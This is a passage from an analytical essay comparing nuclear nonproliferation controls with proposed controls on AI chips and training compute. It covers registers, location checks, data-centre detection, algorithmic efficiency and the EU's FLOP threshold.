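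Montgomery argues more broadly that new technology rarely changes the spread of nuclear weapons much, because it meets obstacles at four stages. First, the technology has to reach new users, which export controls or better computer security can prevent. The users then have to get it working, which takes tacit knowledge and suitable industry. They also have to fit it into an existing weapons programme, which poor management or weak motivation may hinder. Finally, other governments react with inspections, sabotage or new rules, as they did after discovering Iraq's programme and Khan's network.

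Montgomery applies this to 3D printing, artificial intelligence and satellite imagery. A printer could make some centrifuge parts from a digital file, but its owner would still need skill and special metal powders, and ordering the powders could alert other governments. AI might speed up the design of parts, but it might also help analysts find the workshops that make them. Satellite imagery exposes secret sites, but their builders can also learn from it what to hide. Montgomery may be right about the past, but his examples don't show that countermeasures will always match new ways of evading controls. Other governments tightened the rules only after they noticed each failure, and Pakistan kept what it had gained in the meantime.

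### What the statistics show

Kroenig tried to settle the question with data on every country from 1945 to 2000. He recorded whether each had ever received "sensitive" nuclear assistance from a capable supplier, meaning help with weapon design, a significant amount of weapons-grade material, or help building an enrichment or reprocessing plant that could produce it. Twelve countries had received such assistance, including three of the nine that acquired nuclear weapons in the period (China, Israel and Pakistan).

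He used a Cox proportional-hazards model, which estimates how a given factor multiplies the risk that a country without the bomb will get it in a particular year:

risk = baseline risk × e^(b × help)

Here *help* is 1 for a country that has received assistance and 0 for one that has not, and *b* is the number that the model estimates from the data. With controls for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances, democracy and trade, Kroenig found *b* to be 2.093. Since e^2.093 is about 8.1, help raised the risk by 711%. He ran the model again on only the 18 countries that had weapons programmes:

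| Factor | Change in risk, all countries | Change in risk, countries with weapons programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive assistance | +711% | +338% |
| Industry above a set threshold | +2,986% | +2,546% |
| One more point on a 20-point democracy scale | +12% | +12% |

These figures are less precise than they look because so few countries have acquired nuclear weapons. Given the standard error on the first estimate, help could have multiplied the risk by anywhere from about 2 to 28.

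A more serious problem is selection, since suppliers don't choose whom to help at random. Matthew Fuhrmann, another political scientist, found that governments give even civil nuclear aid for strategic reasons, such as strengthening allies or the enemies of their enemies. A country with a dangerous neighbour is likely both to want a bomb and to find a supplier willing to help. Researchers could then mistake the effect of the danger for an effect of the help.

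Kroenig addressed this by matching recipients with similar countries that had received no help, and the estimated effect grew to more than 1,200%. But he could match only on characteristics he had measured, and nobody has a good measure of how badly a government wants a bomb. The effect was less than half as large among countries that already had weapons programmes, as one would expect if motive explained part of the original figure. With so few cases, though, the difference might be due to chance.

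Some of his case studies don't support his argument. He says Egypt failed to get a bomb because suppliers turned it away, but his own list shows it receiving French reprocessing assistance in 1980. Eight of the twelve recipients on the list, including Japan and Brazil, still have no nuclear weapons.

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) found more broadly that ordinary civil help, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors, also makes a country more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and eventually get them. According to the paper's summary, the data covered more than 2,000 cooperation agreements between pairs of countries from 1950 to 2000, and the link was strongest for countries that faced security threats. Selection is a problem here too, because a government that is quietly considering a bomb has good reason to sign such agreements. CSIS adds that governments hide their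 weapons programmes, so researchers often have to guess when one began or ended.

Kroenig and Kemp largely describe different kinds of foreign help, although they seem to contradict each other. The three recipients that got the bomb by 2000 had help from a government. France built Israel a reactor and a reprocessing plant and trained its scientists, and Chinese technicians stayed in Pakistan until the enrichment plant they were helping with was fully working. Libya and Iran got parts and incomplete drawings from Khan, but had nobody at hand who knew how to make the machines run well.

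### Delay, prevention and demand

Among supply controls, the evidence is therefore strongest for governments refusing to give one another direct help with enrichment, reprocessing and weapon design. It is weaker for lists of controlled goods. These lists probably delayed the Iraqi and Libyan programmes, though nobody has convincingly measured by how much, and they made Libya's purchases easier to trace. They did not prevent Pakistan or North Korea from getting the bomb, and they did not end the Iraqi or Libyan programme by themselves.

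Delaying a weapons programme is useful if other governments use the time to stop it. American and British officials used the delay in Libya's programme to infiltrate its supply network and reach an agreement with Libya. Other governments had more than ten years between Khan's theft and Pakistan's first weapon but did not stop the programme.

Motives matter, since many countries that could build a bomb have not. Kroenig's own figures also suggest this, as being allied to a nuclear-armed state cut the estimated risk by about 83%, although that result is statistically weak. Kemp is right that policy should pay more attention to demand, but he doesn't show that demand is easier to control. Pakistan wanted a bomb mainly because it feared India, whose 1974 test spurred its programme on, and no export rule or alliance on offer removed that fear.

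Kemp's argument is strongest when applied to the future. As more countries become able to build simple centrifuges in their own workshops, export controls will delay fewer of them, and fewer will reveal their programs through purchases abroad.

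## Can AI chips be controlled as fissile material is?

Kemp's objection to controls on centrifuges was that a small team of engineers could build a basic one without foreign help. No small team can build an advanced AI chip, and the case for controlling compute begins with that difference. Sastry and colleagues argue that the most capable models need huge amounts of compute, that few firms can make the chips, that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and that outsiders can find the buildings that house large numbers of chips.

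### The case for compute

Much evidence indicates that the leading models need enormous compute. The compute that developers used to train notable AI models doubled about every six months and grew 350 million-fold over the 13 years to 2023. Better chips explain little of this growth. Computing power per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years, which amounts to less than a hundredfold increase over the same period. Most of the rest came from developers buying more chips and wiring them together. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, 10,000 times as much as GPT-2. He thinks another 10,000-fold increase is possible by 2030.

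Developers spend this much because the returns have been reliable. A model's prediction errors fall smoothly as its training compute rises, so a developer can roughly estimate the gain before paying for it. But this evidence is about the most capable general models. Sastry and colleagues accept that specialised systems can do impressive things with much less compute, so a small system might still be dangerous in one field.

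The supply of AI chips depends on several near-monopolies. According to Sastry and colleagues' figures from 2020 to 2023, the American company Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs, the type of chip most developers use. This share excludes the AI chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. TSMC in Taiwan had about 90% of the market for manufacturing other companies' most advanced chips, and Samsung had the rest. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines TSMC needs to print extremely fine circuits with ultraviolet light. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists TSMC, Samsung and Intel as the only makers of the most advanced processors, but that information is also from 2023, and market shares may have changed since.

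Sastry and colleagues compare these near-monopolies with the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls, each of which has between 6 and 59 makers. This comparison makes chips look easy to control, because dual-use goods such as machine tools are the part of nuclear trade that suppliers find hardest to control. Enrichment is a fairer comparison. Four companies hold more than 99% of that market, which is nearly as concentrated as chipmaking, yet fourteen states have had enrichment plants. Market share therefore doesn't show who could build a plant if nobody would sell to them.

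It is harder to start making chips than centrifuges. ASML's machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, whereas the teams that Kemp studied built prototype centrifuges in a year or two. The difference matters less if a government will accept a worse product. Some analysts think a country could make high-end chips without ASML's best machines, though with a significant loss of efficiency, and Stalin's uranium mines show that some governments will accept almost any sacrifice. A developer can partly make up for poor chips by using more of them and more electricity.

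Chips are easiest to withhold when the user doesn't own them. Most AI developers rent chips from cloud companies, mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google outside China. The cloud company keeps the hardware and can cut a customer off at any time. Nuclear exporters rarely have that much control, since the customer keeps a reactor once it is delivered. The closest nuclear equivalent is the sealed Urenco centrifuges that French and American operators run without learning how they work. When a developer buys its own chips, the seller has to rely on promises and inspections, much as a reactor exporter does.

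Large installations are also hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues describe a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips in which each group of eight draws 10.2 kilowatts. The cluster needs more than 25 megawatts before cooling, roughly as much as 20,000 American homes. Belfield gives two larger examples. An Amazon campus beside a nuclear power station is designed for 960 megawatts, and a possible training run in 2030 would need 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. Nobody can build on that scale without permits, a grid connection and a lot of money.

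### Is a chip uranium or a centrifuge?

Sastry and colleagues compare AI chips with uranium in an appendix. In the main text, they liken chips to refined uranium, training to enrichment, and a model below or above some level of capability to the enriched product. They offer a different mapping in a footnote, because chips carry out the training and are not the material being processed.

| Nuclear | AI, in the main text | AI, in the footnote |
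|---|---|---|
| Mining and refining | Chip fabrication | No counterpart |
| Refined uranium | Chips | Data |
| Centrifuge | No counterpart | Chip |
| Enrichment plant | Data centre | Data centre |
| Enrichment | Training | Training |
| Low or highly enriched uranium | Less or more capable model | Less or more capable model |

The footnote's comparison of chips to centrifuges, and of trained models to enriched uranium, is the better one. A government that removes another country's highly enriched uranium takes away the material for its bombs. Removing chips leaves behind the models already trained on them, just as removing centrifuges leaves behind the uranium already enriched. The IAEA's most exact methods also apply to material, which inspectors can weigh and analyse. For centrifuges, governments have relied more on export rules and intelligence, the part of the nuclear system that Khan's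 network got around.

If a chip is a centrifuge, a data centre has a capacity, and we can estimate how long it would take to do a given amount of work. This is close to the calculation for breakout time:

training time = training compute ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved)

An H100 can theoretically perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, and 40% of that is a reasonable assumption for a large training run. At that rate, the cluster of 20,000 would perform 8 × 10^18 operations a second. It would match GPT-4's training compute in 29 days and reach 10^26 FLOP in 145 days. The American government for a time wanted developers to report training runs at that level.

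An enrichment plant reaches weapons grade sooner if it starts with partly enriched uranium, and uranium already at 60% needs little further work. A developer can take a similar shortcut by starting with an existing model. Ansari cites an estimate that fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model, typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute. But inspectors can't weigh a finished model as they can a stock of uranium, because the model is a file.

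*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. Their topics include the first years of a powerful new technology, rivalry between states, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Only some of them liken chips to fissile material. Hatz searched for works that make the nuclear comparison, so the count does not measure how common the comparison is in AI governance research as a whole.

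Hatz defends the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons against critics, who often say the two are too different for it to be useful, by arguing that most of its uses don't depend on close similarity. Researchers can draw on it for a vocabulary for deterrence and arms races, learn from approaches that failed, such as the Baruch Plan, and use it to make radical proposals respectable enough to discuss. This is a good defence of reading nuclear history, but it gives less support to the argument that an inventory of chips would work because inventories of uranium have. That argument transfers a policy directly from one field to the other, and Hatz accepts that this does require the two fields to be alike.

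### Two ways to copy the nuclear rules

AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, take the comparison more literally than most. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they want governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". They expect the great powers to restrain one another mainly through the threat of sabotage. The chip controls are meant to keep chips from terrorist groups and small pariah states, which are harder to deter.

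Under this scheme, anyone selling high-end AI chips would need a licence that names the chips, the recipient and any planned transfers. Companies with a good record might get an exemption if they reported every resale or move. Officials would visit buyers and use tamper-evident cameras to check that the chips were still there. When an owner declared a chip broken or obsolete, someone would have to verify its disposal so that it couldn't be secretly resold.

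The nuclear history behind the comparison is weak in places. Hendrycks and colleagues write that states that secured uranium could limit the spread of dangerous capabilities, but Groves's attempt to corner the supply of ore did not stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. They also compare the effect of compute on a model's abilities with the effect of the quantity of fissile material on a weapon's yield. They support the claim about compute by citing a correlation of over 95% between training compute and scores on standard tests. The claim about yield is weaker, because designers learned to make weapons with less plutonium than the Nagasaki bomb contained.

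Chip controls are also poorly suited to stopping terrorists. A terrorist group is unlikely to spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a leading model. It would be much more likely to run one that somebody else had trained, and Sastry and colleagues estimate that a single copy of a large model needs perhaps a few dozen chips. A tracking system that can notice a missing cluster of 20,000 chips could easily overlook a few dozen. Hendrycks and colleagues propose separate measures to protect models from theft, which probably matter more against terrorists than the chip inventory does.

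Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would set safety and security standards and check whether countries met them, as the IAEA does for nuclear material. A second treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would forbid members from exporting large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country the agency had not found compliant. It is modelled on Article III of the NPT, which makes safeguards a condition of nuclear exports. This model suits chips if they are treated as equipment, like centrifuges, because the nuclear suppliers' trigger list applies the same condition to equipment.

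He would build it up in four steps:

1. Chipmakers give each advanced chip a unique identity, and companies report transfers to a register.
2. Suppliers document every change of hands, and auditors check them at random.
3. Makers add security features to the chips, such as a way to verify their location.
4. Members stop supplying large quantities to countries outside the system.

The treaty would need only a few members at first, because the important companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. It would also cover few goods. Belfield cites an estimate that the most advanced AI chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips, so makers of phones and cars could ignore the treaty.

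Belfield argues that chips are better suited to export controls than uranium in one respect, because they are hard to stockpile. Plutonium from the 1960s still works in a bomb, but AI chips become outdated within a few years, so a country that loses its supply soon can't compete with the leaders. This advantage matters only against a country that wants to keep up. The cluster of 20,000 H100s could train a model on the scale of GPT-4 in a month, and it will still be able to do so after much better chips exist, for as long as the hardware lasts. If models at a certain level of capability are dangerous in themselves, old chips that can train them remain dangerous even when they are no longer competitive.

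Belfield acknowledges that his plan depends on the largest models continuing to need more compute in large, visible installations. He also expects some countries to resent a division between those that may buy chips and those that may not, as many have resented the NPT.

### Finding the data centres

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) groups ten ways of detecting violations by whose cooperation they require. A government can use satellites, informants, customs records, bank records and electricity data without another country's permission. It needs that permission to inspect data centres, chip factories and AI companies. Making chips report their own location or use also requires the manufacturers' agreement.

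Nuclear inspectors rely heavily on physical evidence. Sastry and colleagues point out that chips aren't radioactive, so they are harder to detect at ports and borders. A training run also leaves no physical trace like the uranium particles found at Fordow. It may leave computer records, but the operator controls those.

Hendrycks and colleagues think satellites could easily detect undeclared data centres. Sastry and colleagues also expect most data centres to be easy to identify in satellite images, but think some could be hidden underground or inside other industrial sites, although nobody has shown that this would work for an AI supercomputer. A bigger difficulty is that most large data centres hold ordinary computing equipment, and their buildings look much the same as those that hold AI chips. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres of the largest class,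 above roughly 100 megawatts, existed in 2023, which is few enough for inspectors to visit if they were allowed in.

A site's electricity use gives a rough idea of how much computing it could do. It is a weaker guide to the purpose, because climate models and drug simulations also run for weeks at high power. Ansari found no published study of how often a search based on power use would raise false alarms. Software with access to a cloud company's own measurements can identify the purpose better. In one test it recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but the test included no attempts to fool the software, which inspectors would have to expect.

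Small training runs are much harder to see. BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about one thirty-fifth of Belfield's figure for GPT-4. Its training used around 150 kilowatts on average, too little for a satellite analyst to notice. Start-ups have also trained models with up to 10 billion parameters, or learned weights, on machines spread across continents and linked by the ordinary internet. Ansari reports that it is unclear whether this method can keep up with the largest models. If it can, there may be no single large building to find even when models of that size are trained.

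For now, AI inspectors have an advantage over nuclear inspectors because the most capable AI models have come from the largest installations, which are easier to find. The enrichment plant that nuclear inspectors most fear is far smaller than a commercial one. The advantage will last only as long as the dangerous models are also the biggest.

### Counting the chips

A chip register should be easier to keep than a reprocessing plant's records of nuclear material, because inspectors can count chips one by one. Belfield thinks a basic register could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

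Inspectors would not have to check every chip. Suppose that a share *f* of the chips listed at a site are missing, and inspectors pick *n* entries at random and go to look for them. The chance that they notice nothing is

(1 − f)^n

If 1% of a site's chips are missing, inspectors who check 300 at random have about a 5% chance of finding every one of those in place. The number of checks needed is nearly the same whether the site has 20,000 chips or a million. To catch a loss of 0.1% with the same confidence, they would need about 3,000 checks. Chip inspectors can always become more certain by checking more chips, unlike the operators of a reprocessing plant with a faulty scale.

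The calculation depends on inspectors being able to tell a listed chip from a substitute. Someone could copy a serial number from one chip to another, so engineers have looked for identifiers that are harder to fake, such as the tiny accidental differences between chips from the same production line. Ansari cites work suggesting that this method needs more research. Chips also break, so an operator could claim that missing chips were scrapped. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want officials to verify disposal, which would be tedious with millions of chips.

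A register covers only the chips that companies report, so it matters how many have already been diverted. Belfield wrote in 2024 that most assessments found some diversion of chips despite American export controls, but that it was relatively small and insignificant. Ansari notes documented cases of chips reaching restricted buyers through third countries. Neither says how many chips were diverted.

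"Relatively small" can be misleading here, just as a 1% error is misleading at a reprocessing plant, because the concern is whether the missing chips are enough for a project, not their share of sales. On the assumptions above, 10,000 H100s could match GPT-4's training compute in about 58 days. If sellers shipped a million such chips in a year, 10,000 would be 1% of the total. An official who kept losses to 1% would be doing well by the standards of most customs services but could still have missed enough chips for a substantial training run.

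Customs records can help narrow the search. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for countries that import far more AI chips than their known data centres could use. A surplus would be a reason to ask questions and perhaps send inspectors. The United States already does something similar for weapons through its Blue Lantern programme, in which officials check buyers before and after shipment.

### Asking a chip where it is

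Governments could also use the chip itself to help verify its location. Unlike uranium, an AI chip is a computer with a network connection, and some chips already contain security features that could support such a check.

The method uses the speed of light. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, which identifies that chip and no other, and sends it back. The server measures how long this took. A signal can't travel faster than light, so

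maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip answers a server within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 km away. The limit is nearer 1,000 km if the signal travels through fibre-optic cable, where light is about a third slower. A slow answer shows very little about the chip's location, because slow equipment can make it seem farther away than it is. Equipment can't make the chip seem closer, so a quick answer is good evidence that it is nearby. Using several servers narrows the estimate, because the chip must be within range of all of them.

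Hendrycks and colleagues expect to locate chips to within tens to hundreds of kilometres. This is usually enough to identify the country but not the building, and it may not be enough near a border. Ansari cites a study that estimated that a network of several dozen servers would cost under $1 million over several years. This is very little compared with the price of the chips. The study concluded that a software-only version was feasible on chips in the near future, and gave the H100 as an example of a chip that already has suitable security hardware.

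The check works only if the secret key stays inside the chip, and it can't locate a chip that doesn't respond. Smugglers would therefore keep their chips from responding. To deter this, some designs would make a chip slow down or stop unless it regularly receives a new licence. One proposal would cut an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal performance.

No nuclear exporter has ever had the power to shut down remotely what it sold. The IAEA can't switch off a centrifuge from Vienna, and governments would probably not have joined if it could. Whoever issued the licences for AI chips, most likely the United States for now, could shut down another country's data centres during a dispute. The designers have suggested requiring approval from a majority of several governments, but Ansari reports that nobody has worked this out in detail. Location checks that only report where a chip is are much easier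 to accept than checks that can also disable it, but they achieve less.

### What is ready, and what the law requires

Ansari rates 20 hardware-related measures by how far engineers have got with them. Some measures appear at more than one level because a simple version is further along than a secure one. The main examples are:

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud companies' billing records, power monitoring, analysis of trade data, physical inspection, export controls |
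| Near term, needing engineering but no basic research | Chip registers, location checks by software, identity checks on cloud customers |
| Needing research and development | Meters on the chip that count operations, proof of how a developer trained a model, off-switches in the hardware |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several governments have signed with their own digital keys |

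The ratings are about engineering, so physical inspection, which needs no new technology, counts as usable now even though a country would still have to let inspectors in. The measures that an international treaty would most need are generally the least developed.

A nuclear inspector who finds highly enriched uranium knows roughly what happened in the plant, but an inspector can't learn anything about a model by looking at the chips that trained it. In one proposed scheme for proving what was trained, the chips would save a short digital fingerprint of the model's weights at intervals during training, and the developer would keep a full record of the run. Inspectors would later take fingerprints from a sample of chips and rerun parts of the recorded training on computers both sides trust to see whether the results match. The approach is plausible, but its designer says no one has yet invented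 secure and efficient versions.

Counting operations is also harder than it sounds. The H100 already has counters that record them, but Nvidia included these to help engineers find faults. The owner can reach them through the chip's built-in software, so a government that wanted to cheat could get around them without much trouble. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure meters, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. If the companies had started in April 2026, when Ansari's paper appeared, enough chips would be in use by late 2031 at the earliest and perhaps not until 2034. By then more countries may be able to make advanced chips, in which case the present suppliers could no longer insist on the meters.

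Ansari sensibly lowers the standard. A well-equipped state can probably defeat the protection on any single chip in a laboratory, but doing this to thousands of chips, one at a time, would be very expensive. The protection therefore doesn't have to be unbreakable, as long as breaking it leaves marks that an inspector can find later, which is all an IAEA seal does. Tampering at the factory would be a worse problem, because it could affect a whole production run at once.

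The law requires much less than any of this. According to Ansari, the European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but relies on the figures developers report. A US order of October 2023 required reports on large training runs and large computing clusters, but President Trump's administration revoked it in January 2025. Britain relies on voluntary testing. When Ansari wrote in 2026, none of the three had an independent technical way to check reported compute. US export controls restrict who may buy the chips, but don't by themselves let officials verify where the chips are after the sale.

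### Lessons from nuclear inspections

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) is fairly optimistic that governments could close this gap. He looked at treaties on nonproliferation, American and Soviet arsenals, and nuclear tests. For each kind, the strongest widely used verification system has had no known major failure. That is encouraging, but there were at most a few known attempts at serious cheating, and other violations may have gone undetected.

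The IAEA's original full safeguards, which were weaker than today's, concentrated on declared plants and repeatedly missed secret ones, although in every case somebody discovered the weapons programme, or the government abandoned it, before it produced a bomb. An AI agreement that only audited registered data centres would be just as prone to miss secret ones. National intelligence agencies now give the IAEA tips about suspicious sites, and an AI inspectorate would presumably need them too.

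Baker thinks the usual objections to inspection are manageable because governments have accepted similar burdens before. Nearly all states have disclosed where their civil nuclear sites are, and the Americans and Soviets told each other the locations of their nuclear bases. By his rough calculation, inspecting the data centres used for large-scale AI development would cost about the same as nuclear inspections or less. He is less convincing on secrecy. Theft is a bigger risk when inspecting a data centre than a power reactor, because the most valuable thing there may be a file that a spy could copy. Baker recognises this and proposes developing inspection methods that reveal nothing about the models or the customers' data, so his optimism depends on that work succeeding.

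He also recommends starting with an incomplete system that governments can expand quickly. International nuclear inspections began with research reactors and only later covered all of a country's nuclear facilities. The Americans and Soviets inspected each other's medium-range missiles before they allowed inspections of long-range ones, which mattered more to them. A register kept by six companies would be a similar beginning, and officials would learn how to run it before much depended on it.

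Governments usually tightened nuclear controls only after a scare, such as the discovery of Iraq's hidden programme. Iraq had not yet built a weapon, so governments had time to change the rules.

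## Does a dangerous AI system need a fixed amount of compute?

A nuclear chain reaction dies out if there is too little fissile material, however good the weapon's design. The IAEA can therefore keep the same significant quantities from year to year.

Nobody knows of a comparable minimum for AI. The compute needed for a given capability depends on the training method and the data, and developers keep improving both. The usual measure of this progress is algorithmic efficiency, which includes gains from better data despite its name. If it triples, a developer can reach the same capability with a third of the compute.

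### A training run that shrinks

Suppose that some dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP to train today, and that a developer wants to finish in 90 days. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40% of that. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so one chip gets through 3.1 × 10^21 operations and the developer needs about 32,000 chips. If efficiency then improves by a factor *g* every year, the number needed after *t* years is

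chips = 32,000 ÷ g^t

| Years from now | Chips needed if efficiency improves threefold a year | Chips needed if it improves sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| 1 | 10,700 | 5,400 |
| 2 | 3,600 | 890 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 150 |

These figures are illustrative, because nobody has identified a capability that becomes dangerous at 10^26 FLOP and the calculation holds chip performance constant. But they give an idea of the problem an inspector would face. At the power draw of the H100 cluster that Sastry and colleagues describe, 32,000 chips need about 41 megawatts before cooling. A cluster of 150 chips needs about 190 kilowatts, not much more than BLOOM's developers used in 2022. A satellite analyst could find the larger installation but probably not the smaller one.

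Better chips would make the run cheaper still. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the growth in computing power per dollar at about 1.5-fold a year over six decades. Three years of that growth, combined with threefold yearly gains in efficiency, would cut the cost of the capability about 90-fold. Centrifuges similarly lowered the price of a separative work unit (SWU), but a significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium still takes about 5,400 SWU, whatever machine is used.

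### How fast is efficiency improving?

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls about sixfold a year. Most of them work at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability, and then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

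Here *k* is how much capability increases with extra compute, and *b* is the quality of the methods and data. Estimating *k* requires groups of models that differ in compute but share the same methods. Only three groups had enough data, each a generation of Meta's Llama with four models. The average *k* was 0.168, and *b* rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. A developer can therefore keep capability the same while ln(training compute) falls by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or 1.77, each year. Since e^1.77 is about 6, each year's model needs about a sixth of the previous year's compute.

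Twelve models from one company are weak evidence for the value of *k*. Llama 3.1 alone implies a twentyfold improvement a year, while the two older generations imply four- or fivefold. Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses a simpler method. For each of a series of scores on a composite test, the author found the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and drew a line through them. The compute needed to reach a given score falls 16-fold a year on the median line, and nearly 60-fold on an average that the author weighted by judgement. One line implies a 30,000-fold fall each year and another only a twofold fall, and several run through just two or three models.

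A critic argued in the comments that the result came mainly from Llama 3.1 and Grok 3, whose developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. According to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, leaving out both models gave a weighted average of 44-fold a year and the same median, and the critic withdrew the claim. The critic still thought the method unreliable, but agreed that threefold a year was too low for this kind of progress. The critic forecast that the compute needed for one level of capability would fall roughly 13-fold in the year to September 2026.

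The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and others, which covered only the initial stage of training. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews all these estimates and gives tenfold a year as its author's best guess. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a lower figure that other researchers estimated from the falling price of running open-weight models.

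| Estimate | What it covers | Fall per year | Range given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and others, 2024 | Initial training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | The most capable models, leaving out distilled ones | 6× | 1–50× |
| MIRI | The cheapest model at each score, 2023–2025 | 16× or 60×; overall guess 20× | 2–200× |
| Epoch AI | All stages of training | 10× | 2–50× |
| Price-based estimate | Running open-weight models, after allowing for cheaper chips | 3.2× | 1.5–6.8× |

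The ranges have different confidence levels, so they are only roughly comparable. The estimates also aren't independent, because the MIRI author used Epoch AI's figures for training compute.

They also measure different things. MIRI's author measured catch-up, which is how fast the compute needed for a capability falls once somebody has achieved it. Other researchers want to know how much the leading models would improve with better methods and the same compute. Catch-up can be faster, because followers know that the goal is achievable and can train on the output of existing models. The catch-up rate matters most to a government trying to keep certain actors from acquiring a known capability, but its estimate is the noisiest.

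In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) used one set of 809 language models to estimate how fast the compute needed for a given score falls, and got very different rates. Improvements shared across the whole field cut that compute 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or about threefold a year. The researchers also looked at the smallest models that could reach one fairly low score. Among major developers, the compute required fell 50-fold over roughly two years, or sevenfold a year. With small developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold, or about ninetyfold a year.

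Some of those very small models may have scored well because they were trained for the test. But someone trying to evade a control needs only one good training method, so the average for the field understates the problem. A threefold yearly improvement looks too slow for recent models, and the evidence for a sixtyfold one is weak. This uncertainty matters less than it might seem, because even a twofold yearly improvement would cut the 32,000 chips to 4,000 in three years, and a tenfold one would cut them to 32.

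### Laws that count FLOP

Falling compute requirements make it harder for laws to identify dangerous models by their training compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities". *Article 51* of the Act requires the European Commission to amend this threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary, and also lets it designate a model based on its capabilities, whatever its compute.

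In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

Whether the Commission should raise or lower the threshold depends on what the threshold is for. To single out the leading models, the Commission has to raise it, because the largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). To catch every model with a certain dangerous capability, the Commission has to lower it, perhaps by a factor of three to ten each year.

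Developers can use distillation to get a capable model below the threshold without waiting for better methods. They collect a large "teacher" model's answers to many questions and train a smaller "student" model to give the same answers, or to assign the same probabilities to each possible next word. According to Epoch AI, an early student called DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and took only 3% of the compute. If that ratio held for a teacher trained with 10^26 FLOP, the student would take 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the European threshold.

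The teacher can train any number of students, whereas a plant uses up partly enriched uranium as it enriches it further. A regulator could add the teacher's compute to the student's. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 apply similar reasoning to the wider class of general-purpose models. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, explains that an efficient variant of a larger model belongs to that class if the larger model does. But officials can apply such a rule only if they know that a developer used distillation, and developers often don't disclose it.

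Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce a capability that a teacher model already has, but it does not by itself produce new ones. If much of the rapid catch-up depends on teacher models, then a government that stopped the largest dangerous models, or guarded access to their outputs, would also slow the developers who are catching up.

Developers are also putting more compute into stages after the initial training. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems whose answers a program can check, such as math or coding exercises. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make successful attempts more likely. Developers used this method to build reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. According to the MIRI post, these later stages probably still took less than a tenth as much compute as the initial training for most models in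 the data, though Grok 4 was an exception.

Reinforcement learning is part of training, so its compute should count towards a threshold on cumulative training compute like Europe's. But developers publish little about how much compute they use for it, which makes their figures hard to check. A developer can also do more reinforcement learning on a finished model, which might take the model over the threshold after customers have started to use it.

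A threshold on training compute does not count the compute used for inference. An operator can often get better answers from a reasoning model by letting it run longer, so some of the capability now depends on compute used when the model runs. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* compares two Qwen models released about seven months apart. The newer one used about a tenth of the training compute and scored better, but it cost more to run because its answers were much longer. Under a law based only on training FLOP, the newer model would rank as the less worrying of the two.

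It is unclear how much inference costs would deter an attacker. The MIRI post cites research in which language models developed working software exploits for about $24 each, which would hardly stop a criminal. The critic in the comments replied that costs still matter for most of the economically useful work that models do. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) adds that if dangerous results required a lot of inference, only large clusters could produce them, and inspectors might already be monitoring those clusters.

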